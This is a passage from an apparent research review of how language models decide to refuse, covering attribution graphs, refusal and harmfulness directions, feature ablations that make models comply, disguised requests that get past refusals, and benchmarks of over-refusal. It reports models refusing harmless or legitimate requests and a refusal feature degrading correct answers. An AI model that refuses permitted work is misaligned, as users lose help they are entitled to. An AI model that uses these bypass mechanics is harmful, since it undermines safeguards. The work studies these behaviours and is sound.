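The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the edges into a feature simply add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold.

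Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for harmful requests has a total input of 10. Of this, 6 comes from a feature for making bombs, 1 from a feature for the word "bomb" and 3 from error nodes. Researchers can trace the input from the two features back towards the prompt, but not the input from the error nodes, because an error node has no incoming edges and no description.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes those with little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

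The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. If the graph has an edge from "making a bomb" to "harmful request", suppressing the first feature should weaken the second. Researchers often suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value instead of to zero. The effects have mostly matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's replies, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the expected changes inside the model.

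Even when the error nodes are small, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance.

### From specific harms to harmful requests

A graph for one prompt does not show whether the same features matter for other prompts, so Lindsey and colleagues also used global weights, which estimate how strongly two features connect across many contexts. The raw weights can mislead because all the features share one residual stream, and many pairs have large raw weights but are never active together. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each raw weight by the average activity of the source feature when the target is active.

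They started at a general "harmful request" feature and followed these weights backwards to the features for specific harms described earlier, and forwards to refusal features deeper in the model. This is the basis for the suggestion that finetuning built a general feature out of separate ideas of harm from pretraining.

As a check, Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 harmful prompts of many kinds. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another, so "the harmful-requests feature" is a name for a group. These features formed several loose clusters according to what they wrote to the residual stream. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

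In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also found several refusal features with different triggers. They used a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for two models at once. The two models were the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has one strength shared by both models but a separate direction in each. If the direction in the base model has a length close to zero, the feature probably belongs only to the chat model.

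One of these chat-only features was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to stereotypes. It was strongly active on the statement "I really don't like french people!" and inactive on "How to build a bomb?" These few prompts cannot establish exactly what either feature represents, but they show that finetuning had not merged everything objectionable into one feature.

It is less clear how much of this structure finetuning creates. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The features may form after pretraining, or the transcoders may have missed features the model already had, because ordinary web text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request. The crosscoder was trained on both web and chat data, which avoids this problem. However, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot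 distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. They also found that an earlier type of crosscoder had labelled many features as chat-only when the base model had them too.

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* studies copies of an open model saved at different stages of training. Harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining steered the finished chat model only modestly, while those from any stage after pretraining worked much better. This fits a middle position, in which pretraining produces a rough, general representation of harm and later training makes it affect the model's behaviour much more strongly.

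### When refusal is the default

In the cases so far, something in the prompt has to switch refusal on. Questions about unknown people work the other way round.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says that it cannot find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. These features received their main input from features that are active in nearly any conversation between a person and an assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names added to this input, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

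When the prompt was about Michael Jordan, the same "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for Jordan had activated features that represent known people and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features, which are active by default. The model replied "Basketball".

In the notation used earlier, a refusal for harm occurs when f(x) > θ, where f(x) is the strength of the harm-related feature. A refusal for ignorance occurs when

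b − k(x) > θ,

where b is a constant push towards declining and k(x) is how strongly the model recognises what the question is about. If b is already greater than θ, then the model declines unless recognition stops it.

Interventions partly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name sports apparently at random, including chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

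The circuit can also fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active even though the model did not know the answer, and suppressing them strongly enough eventually made it decline. Here the features measured something closer to familiarity with the name than to knowledge of the papers.

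A trigger list could not feasibly explain these refusals, because it would need an entry for every name that the model does not recognise. "Michael Batkin" has nothing in common with other unknown names except that the model has learned little about any of them. A property such as "the model does not recognise the subject" is much shorter and covers new names. It also depends on both the prompt and the model, so another model with different training data could answer the same question.

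### The "B O M B" case

For a direct request to make a bomb, the graph described earlier ran from "bomb" and "make" to features for making a bomb, and then to features for harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues found further evidence that the idea of making a bomb mattered, using a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word out and began to comply before it refused. Activating a "make a bomb" feature as the model wrote the word could make it refuse at once, but activating more general bomb features never raised the probability of an immediate refusal above 6%.

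In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a less successful disguise. The prompt spelled the word as "B O M B", told the model to put the letters together and asked how to make one. The model refused. Chen and Lindsey had intended this prompt as a baseline and expected it to fall between the direct request and the successful disguise.

In the graph, the model combined the letters into "bomb", which activated bomb and weapon features, and these contributed to features for harmful requests and refusals. But the researchers found no features specific to making a bomb. The word "make" weakly promoted one early harmful-request feature and otherwise had little effect.

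If "make" had so little influence, changing it should not stop the refusal. The researchers replaced it with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question, and the model still refused. It replied that it does not give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the prompt had not asked for any. The model also refused the shorter question "How do I detect a B O M B?"

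The comparison with the other ways of giving the word shows how specific the effect is:

| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | refuses | answers |
| As separate letters | refuses | refuses |
| As the initials of other words | begins to comply, then refuses | answers |

Further tests with prompts alone confirmed that spelling out the letters, which was meant as a disguise, made the model more likely to refuse than asking normally did.

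The researchers then made a second graph to find out why the reply mentioned "creating" explosives. The model had already written "I do not provide", so the rest of the sentence had to name something objectionable. According to the graph, the model combined the idea of a bomb, still present from the prompt, with a tendency to name something it would refuse. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the model instead declined to help identify "specific individuals or groups". When they suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which described the question correctly. The opening words of the sentence therefore partly determined the reason the model gave for refusing.

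None of this explains why the model began to refuse. The general "bomb" feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it cannot be the whole cause, because it was even more active on the normally written question about detecting a bomb, which the model answered. When the researchers traced the early harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spaced letters resemble disguised requests that the model learned to refuse in training. A feature for obscured text that was active on other disguised prompts and connected to the harmful-request features would have supported this idea, but they did not find one.

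The graph still made a real contribution. The researchers needed only a prompt to confirm their prediction, and anybody with access to the model could have run the same test. But an outside tester would have had little reason to try it, since refusing a disguised request for bomb instructions looks like exactly what the model should do. The graph pointed to the word worth changing. (Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting, and it concerns one word in one model.)

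For a direct request, "the model represents the request as harmful" explains the refusal well. The harmful-request features were also active for the prompt with spaced letters, but that prompt was a harmless request about detection. Predicting the model's behaviour from whether requests are actually harmful would have failed here, while a crude trigger such as "'bomb' spelled out in separate letters" would have worked. A general feature can have narrow triggers that you couldn't guess from its name.

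Feature names can mislead in other ways. The published example texts for one feature in the "bomb" group made it look specific to making bombs, because they came from a dataset that was too narrow. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, the feature was at least as active on a username containing "bomb", a question about slang and a bomb emoji.

### Tracing with gradients

Attribution graphs need a transcoder, which is costly to train. A cheaper method starts from the refusal direction r and asks which changes earlier in the model would move the activations along it. Let R = h · r, where h is the activation at the end of the prompt at some middle layer. The gradient ∇R with respect to an earlier activation is the direction in which a small change to that activation would raise R fastest. If a sparse autoencoder has a feature with direction dᵢ at the earlier layer, its score is

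gᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R,

which estimates how much R would rise for each unit of that feature added to the activation.

The earlier hugging example came from this method. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and measured R at layer 15 and the gradient at layer 5. They summed each feature's score over all the tokens in the prompt. They tested three prompts that the model had answered without objection, about hugging a person, running a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium and getting a client to transfer a payment. They then added the highest-scoring features to the model's activations on each prompt to see whether the model would refuse.

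Adding features caused refusals that matched them. When an "infectious disease" feature was added, the model declined to help with the experiment because it might involve a dangerous pathogen. In the hugging case, features with strongly negative scores represented friendly interpretations, such as social gestures and farewells. The same word can therefore make refusal more or less likely, depending on which of its associations the model represents more strongly.

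An edge weight in an attribution graph includes the activity of the source, so an inactive feature contributes nothing. The score g is a gradient and leaves the activity out. If a feature has a score of 2 and an activity of 0, it has not contributed to R, but adding 3 units of it should raise R by about 6. The method therefore finds what could trigger a refusal, which may not be what triggers refusals in practice. The researchers also wrote their prompts to lie close to the border between refusal and compliance, and they do not expect the method to give interpretable features far from that border.

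### Searching for the smallest set of features

A third approach is to find a small set of features whose suppression stops a refusal. Yeo and colleagues first took the ten features in each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each one affected whether the reply would begin with "I", and kept the 20 with the largest effects for each prompt. Choosing by similarity alone failed to find the features that mattered in Gemma-2-2B, and estimating effects without first narrowing the candidates often returned irrelevant features.

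Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, ran a related search on 861 harmful prompts. They started with the features nearest the refusal direction and discarded groups of five whose removal barely changed the probability of "I". Ablating the remaining features made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 70% of the prompts and Gemma-2-2B with 33%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features had no such effect in Llama and made Gemma comply with only five prompts.

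The features found in this way clearly affected refusal, but together they did not give a readable explanation of it. Across all the prompts, there were 110 of them in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Some descriptions of the features involved harm or violence, but most concerned programming and punctuation. The researchers also labelled Llama's features by type of harm, based on the prompts that activated them, and asked three people to do the same from the features' descriptions and example texts. The two sets of labels agreed in 13.42% of cases.

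Many of the features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had returned them. When the researchers left these features out, the ablation worked on far fewer prompts, 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these are the "hydra" features described earlier, which become active when others are suppressed.

These backups may have little to do with recognising harm. In Llama, 74% of them were active on chat-format tokens, almost all of them on the token that marks the beginning of the text. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that first token cannot depend on a request that comes later. Yeo and colleagues left this token out of their search, noting that it comes before any harmful content and has abnormally large activations. Features there might still be needed for a refusal, but they cannot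 distinguish a question about poisoning someone from one about gardening.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

These methods trace refusal back to features that seem to concern harm, but they do not show whether the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine this question in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

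Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers compared these ordinary cases with the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. They had noticed that models refuse less often when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that processing at those tokens is relevant to refusal.

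Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Activations at the end of the template grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request. Adding it to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse them, as adding the refusal direction does.

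Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But the directions came from different token positions, which alone might explain the low similarity, so comparing their effects is a stronger test.

In that test, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If both directions represented harmfulness, they should have had the same effect.

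The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly produces the words of a refusal. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish with this test because "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and a word associated with refusing. When the request was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction produced "No". Taken literally, that answer denies that a bomb could cause harm, so the direction seems more likely to have pushed the model towards the word than to have changed its judgement. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the effect may be shallower than a true decision to decline.

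Zhao and colleagues found separate evidence in disguised harmful requests. For some kinds of disguise, the model's activations still indicated harmfulness while the refusal signal was low. They built a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal alone. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built for this kind of classification. Qwen2's activations therefore contained information about the harmfulness of many requests that it answered anyway.

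Yeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders. They ran their search separately for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every category. Suppressing these shared features did more to stop refusals than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category. They call the shared features refusal features and the others harm features. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, since a feature for harmfulness in general would also appear in every category and so be counted as a refusal feature.

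Their comparison of disguised and plainly worded requests makes the labels "harm" and "refusal" more meaningful. When a disguise succeeded in Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active than for the plain version, but the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active and the harm features 49% less. The Llama result is consistent with the disguise leaving the representation of harm mostly intact but blocking its effect on refusal. In Gemma, the disguise seems to have weakened both representations. The two can therefore change by different amounts, but how much they differ varies between models.

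If a model refuses a harmless request and its activations represent the request as harmful, "it took the request to be harmful" is a reasonable explanation. If they represent it as harmless, something else must have triggered the refusal, and a list of cues in the prompt may explain it better. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions as a weakness and finetunes models so that the two go together, which should make the first kind of explanation apply more often.

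### A refusal feature that changes answers

Refusal features can also affect replies that contain no refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers prefaced each question with a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

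Guessing between two options would give about the same accuracy. A model that consistently hid the right answer would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent strategy to deceive, although accuracy alone is not enough to be sure.

The researchers first checked whether the harmful statement had changed which answer the model represented as true. In 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The model therefore usually still represented the right answer, but this information was not reaching the output.

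To see where it was lost, they examined attention, the part of the computation that attribution graphs don't explain. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and takes more information from the positions that match best. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a feature for needing an answer contributes to the query and the "correct answer" feature contributes to the key. The query and key match, so the head brings forward the correct letter.

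When the prompt contained a harmful statement, another pair of features interfered. A feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" contributed to the query, and features for harmful phrases contributed to the keys. This pair lowered the match between query and keys, with an effect 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The heads then attended about equally to both options and often selected the wrong one. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" alone restored accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

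Intervening on harm detection had less consistent effects. Reducing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but increasing it on the wrong option, so that the model represented that option as more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, while the response to harm passes through a narrower set. Error components also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers could not characterise.

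In texts generally, the feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, such as a template for a legitimate invoice instead of a fake one. In the multiple-choice questions, the only alternative was the wrong answer. The researchers also found signs of a similar interaction when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, which the model usually answers by referring them to a doctor. The harmful statements did not affect the base model, which answered every question correctly, but it is still unknown whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

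## How are lists of refusal triggers drawn up?

Two researchers found the "B O M B" trigger by chance while studying one prompt. Compiling a fuller list requires a more systematic search. Researchers have written sets of prompts that differ in one respect, made models generate lists of the topics they refuse, and scored every word in a large vocabulary.

### Matched prompts

Researchers can test a suspected trigger by putting it in both a harmless question and a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 25 safe questions for each of ten ways a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some are about violence in games, and some ask for the personal details of fictional characters. The unsafe counterparts differ from the safe questions as little as possible, so killing a Python process becomes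 killing a person. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the word "kill".

Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed something violent or illegal in a safe context, such as a game, but only three of the 25 that asked for public information about well-known people and institutions. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% overall, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

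Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to certain words. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during training. Later experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* support the idea that cues in harmful training queries can become triggers.

This explanation fits the can of coke better than some of the other cases. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it could not give such instructions "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply suggests that the model had detected the context and refused anyway. GPT-4's refusals involved the same kind of information rather than the same word. A trigger list for these models would therefore need some broad entries, such as "personal details, even of invented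 people", as well as single words.

When a model refuses a safe question in XSTest, the refusal reveals a weakness that can be added to a list. XSTest cannot show that the list is complete, because a model that answers 25 questions of one type might still refuse a 26th.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of prompts to cover more cases. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each prompt as five new ones that sound harmful but are not. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

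Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One would expect this correlation if the models shared a harm feature but refused at different thresholds θ. One would also expect it if some models had longer trigger lists, so it does not favour either explanation.

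Some of the apparent over-refusals in the hard subset may be correct refusals. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That error rate is low, but it allows for up to 1,440 harmful prompts among the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard subset. Choosing the prompts that models refuse will tend to select these harmful ones.

Newer models refuse few of the prompts in older over-refusal tests. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten test sets to six commercial models and found that the classic over-refusal tests among them were close to saturated (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jordan logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals. A trigger list that mixed the two would partly describe the classifiers.

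Matching prompts more closely can isolate a single property. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set share the same task but have different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or other protein under the strictest controls. The refusal rates of 19 models on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so a list drawn up for one of these models could be almost useless for another.

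A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at telling the levels of risk apart. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

Even this design does not show whether a list of triggers or a natural feature better explains the refusals. The riskiest prompts name their targets with terms such as "toxin" and "select agent", so a list containing those terms and a feature for biological risk would both predict the refusals. Telling the two explanations apart would require harmless tasks that use these terms or risky tasks that avoid them.

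### Rules that do not deserve obedience

The safe prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench contain no objectionable requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied requests that do involve breaking a rule, and varied whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. For example, a tenant might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, or an employee might want to evade a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively.

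The researchers distinguished four reasons why a rule might not deserve obedience: the body imposing it has no authority to do so, its content is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the person subject to it has good grounds for an exception. They combined these four groups, and a control group of fair rules, with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help. Automatic checks removed requests that a model would have a separate reason to refuse, such as those involving forgery, and those where a reasonable person might defend the rule.

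If "asks for help breaking a rule" is the trigger, a model should refuse both requests to get round undeserving rules and control requests, where breaking the rule would be wrong. If the model responds to whether breaking the rule would be wrong, it should refuse only the controls. The researchers tested 18 model configurations, and the results fell between these predictions but closer to the first. The models helped with 4.2% of the control requests and 24.6% of the requests to get round undeserving rules.

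Some of these requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as cybersecurity, which could explain a refusal whether or not the rule was fair. When Pattison and colleagues left them out, the models still refused 59.6% of the requests about undeserving rules. However, the merits of the rule made more difference among the remaining requests. The models helped about 40% of the time when the rule was undeserving and about 7% when it was fair.

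Models vary widely around the average. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to get round rules that didn't deserve to be followed, so "asks for help breaking a rule" predicts their behaviour well. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of these requests, but also with 33.5% of requests to get round fair rules.

In these figures, "refused" includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative but did not help the person do what they had asked. The model that judged the replies also found that about 70% of the unhelpful ones mentioned some harm unrelated to the rule's authority, such as legal trouble for the user, though human reviewers thought it found such harms too often. Even so, many of the models may have been weighing the consequences of breaking the rule, and a refusal on those grounds would not be blind.

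The cases are also not matched as closely as the XSTest pairs. The fair and unfair rules appear in different stories, rather than in one story with a single fact changed, so other differences between the stories could affect the refusal rate.

In their replies, the models often did consider whether the rule deserved obedience. By the judge's count, they did so in 57.5% of the cases with undeserving rules, including more than half of the refusals, and in 4.5% of the controls. The human reviewers found that the judge overcounted here too. The models could therefore recognize in many cases that a rule didn't deserve obedience, even though this did not determine their response. This resembles the earlier finding that a model's activations can represent a request as harmful without the model refusing it.

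### Crawling for forbidden topics

Matched prompts test triggers that somebody has already thought of. To find others, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that uses prefilling, which means supplying the opening words of a model's reply and letting the model continue. Here the opening words begin a list of topics to avoid, which the model then fills in.

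The program works like a web crawler, which follows links from page to page:

1. It picks a seed at random from the terms collected so far. At the start, the only seed is the phrase "a sensitive topic".
2. It asks the model about the seed, prefills the start of a list and keeps the first ten terms that the model adds.
3. It translates any Chinese terms into English and discards those too similar to terms it already has.
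4. It has the model write six requests for help with each new term, then sends those requests to the model. If the model declines to write or to answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused and joins the pool of seeds.

After the crawl, another language model groups the refused terms into topics, because the third step misses many near-duplicates.

Because of the check in the fourth step, the list depends on how the model responds to requests as well as on what it writes about itself. But six requests is a small sample, and the 50% threshold reduces a refusal rate to a yes or no. If the six outcomes are independent, a topic that the model refuses 40% of the time has about a 46% chance of getting onto the list, and one that it refuses 60% of the time has about an 18% chance of being left off.

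The way the crawler tests a term also matters. At first, Rager and colleagues inserted each term into a simple question, such as what the model thought of it. This worked for topics like fraud but missed refusals that depend on the form of a request, such as when a request leaves out necessary information. The model will discuss incomplete requests as a topic and declines only when it receives one. Rager and colleagues solved this by having the model write realistic requests.

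To measure how much of a list the crawler can recover, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose list is known from its public safety training data, which covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of the topics, or 83%, according to the breakdown by category (the paper's abstract gives 31). It found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Most of the topics it missed involved requests that treat the model as human, such as asking it to describe a dream.

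Asking Tulu what it refuses to discuss recovered 28 of the 36 topics and took fewer prompts than the crawler. The crawler's advantage was clearer with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model finetuned for reasoning. Direct questions did not reveal its refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, but the crawler revealed that it refused to discuss Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku discussed these subjects. All the models refused many of the same crime-related topics.

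The crawler also found a failure that a fixed test had missed. Perplexity had finetuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship and had tested the result on a set list of questions. Rager and colleagues crawled a compressed version of the finetuned model, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save computing power. This version still refused ten groups of political topics that the uncompressed version did not, so the two needed different trigger lists even though most people would call them the same model. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version, and the company corrected this in April 2025.

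Some topics on the list explain the model's refusals better than others. The crawler checks topics with requests for help, and requests for help with hacking are often harmful. "Hacking" can therefore get onto the list because the model refuses harmful requests, even if it would explain the history of hacking. The crawler does not check whether the model answers harmless requests on the same topic. DeepSeek's model refused even a harmless request to explain the Tiananmen Square protests, so the topic explains that refusal better than harm does.

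Lists built from refusals can also miss topics that a model avoids in other ways. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that recent Chinese models often respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the government's account. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count these replies as answers.

### Scoring every word

A crawler lists topics and records whether the model refuses each one. Zhang and colleagues instead scored 71,583 words by their tendency to make a model refuse. They call this tendency the model's "fear" of a word, but the term is only a name for the measurement.

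The scores depend on the shared direction described earlier. It came from a crossed design, in which each of the 96 prompts appeared with each of the 24 pairs of words. For prompt p and word pair w, let D(p,w) be the activation with the harm word minus the activation with the neutral word. Each difference splits into four parts:

D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w).

Here μ is the average over all combinations, A(p) is the effect of the prompt, B(w) is the effect of the word, and I(p,w) is the interaction between them, which is the remainder. Because every word appears with every prompt, differences between prompts cannot be mistaken for differences between words.

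In Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which the researchers developed their method, the four parts made up 30%, 32%, 15% and 23% of the total squared length of the differences. The shared part μ was twice as large as the part that distinguished one harm word from another. When the researchers recalculated μ without the prompts and words used for testing, the harm word still moved the activations along μ in 95% of combinations. The further the activations moved, the more refusal tended to rise, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

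Once the direction is fixed, any word can have a score. Let h(p) be the activation just before the reply to prompt p, and h(p + w) the activation when word w is added at the end. The score is

s(w) = the average over prompts of [h(p + w) − h(p)] · u / σ,

where u is μ scaled to length 1, and σ is how much activations typically vary along that direction among OR-Bench's hard prompts. A score of 0.5 means that adding the word moves the activations half of this typical amount towards refusal.

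The researchers scored the words that the model handles as single tokens and the 50,000 most frequent words in English. They averaged each word's score over 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. That makes about 3.4 million combinations of word and prompt, but the model only has to read them, not write replies. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. About 70% of words scored below zero.

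The table is a list of triggers derived from a single direction. The scores estimate the weights w in the earlier sum relating triggers to a feature, and f in that sum is the position of the activations along u.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where in the computation the words have this effect. They first ran the model on each word alone and measured how far the word's own activation pointed along the direction. This did not predict which words had high scores, with rank correlations between −0.35 and 0.04. The movement towards refusal appears later, and the MLPs contribute 73% of it, nearly all in the second half of the model. The model therefore computes a word's effect while processing it, rather than adding up a fixed amount of refusal carried by each word.

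### Do the scores predict refusals?

The researchers tested the table on 40 words from across its range. They appended each word to 64 new prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Half of the prompts were harmless and half were harmful. Words from the bottom 1% of the table lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. The effects of the groups in between were in order of their scores, and the rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92. In seven other models, each with its own direction and table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

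The effect of a word also depends on its position. Harm words raised refusal by 10 to 49 points at the end of a prompt, as reported earlier, and by 0 to 21 points in the middle of the same prompts. The table is based only on words at the end.

The added words may change the request. In one test, the researchers appended ten high-scoring words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A model that interprets a stray sexual term as a request for sexual content may be refusing because it has misread the prompt, as a feature explanation would predict. When the researchers asked in a separate chat which word did not belong, the model could often identify it, but this does not show that it ignored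 the word's meaning when it replied to the original prompt.

Replacing a word avoids this problem if the new word means the same as the old one. In the experiment described earlier, replacing one word in harmless prompts lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Zhang and colleagues later had two other models judge whether the edited prompts still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the replacements and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. The replacements that both accepted lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. Wording therefore affects refusal even when the request stays the same, but the original figures probably overstate the effect.

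When the researchers used the table to choose which word to replace, refusal of harmless prompts from OR-Bench fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced an unimportant word. The two judges were stricter about the replacements chosen using the table, accepting 33% and 53% of them. Among the replacements that both judges accepted, refusal fell by 5 to 20 points.

The table was better for identifying the word that mattered than for predicting the effect of a particular replacement. The difference in score between the old and new words was almost unrelated to the change in refusal. The movement of the activations along the direction, measured in the edited prompt, predicted that change much better, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.80.

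One reason is that the direction responds to more than individual words. Many safe and unsafe XSTest prompts contain the word "kill", which was the most influential word in both groups. Yet the activation of a randomly chosen unsafe prompt lay further towards refusal than that of a randomly chosen safe one between 94% and 99.8% of the time. A list of single words with fixed scores leaves out the information that separates the two groups. In the sum that relates triggers to a feature, that information belongs in combinations of words or in c(x), the term for everything else that moves the feature.

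### How stable is the ranking?

The researchers made a second table for Qwen3.5-4B from 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The rank correlation between the two tables was only 0.32 for the more frequent words. Some words associated with harm ranked very differently in the two tables. The figures below are percentiles, so 97 means a word scored higher than 97% of the vocabulary.

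| Word | Prompts the model tends to refuse | Prompts it almost never refuses |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

Splitting D(p,w) into four parts helps to explain why this can happen. A(p) is the same for every word in a given prompt, so it shifts all the scores equally and cannot change their order. If the interaction I(p,w) were zero, every set of prompts would give the same ranking. The large difference between the tables means that a word's effect depends on the prompt it appears in. "Bomb" may matter more in a request that already looks suspicious than in one about something innocent. The two sets of prompts also differed in length, with an average of 19 words in the first and 90 to 170 in the second, which could explain part of the difference.

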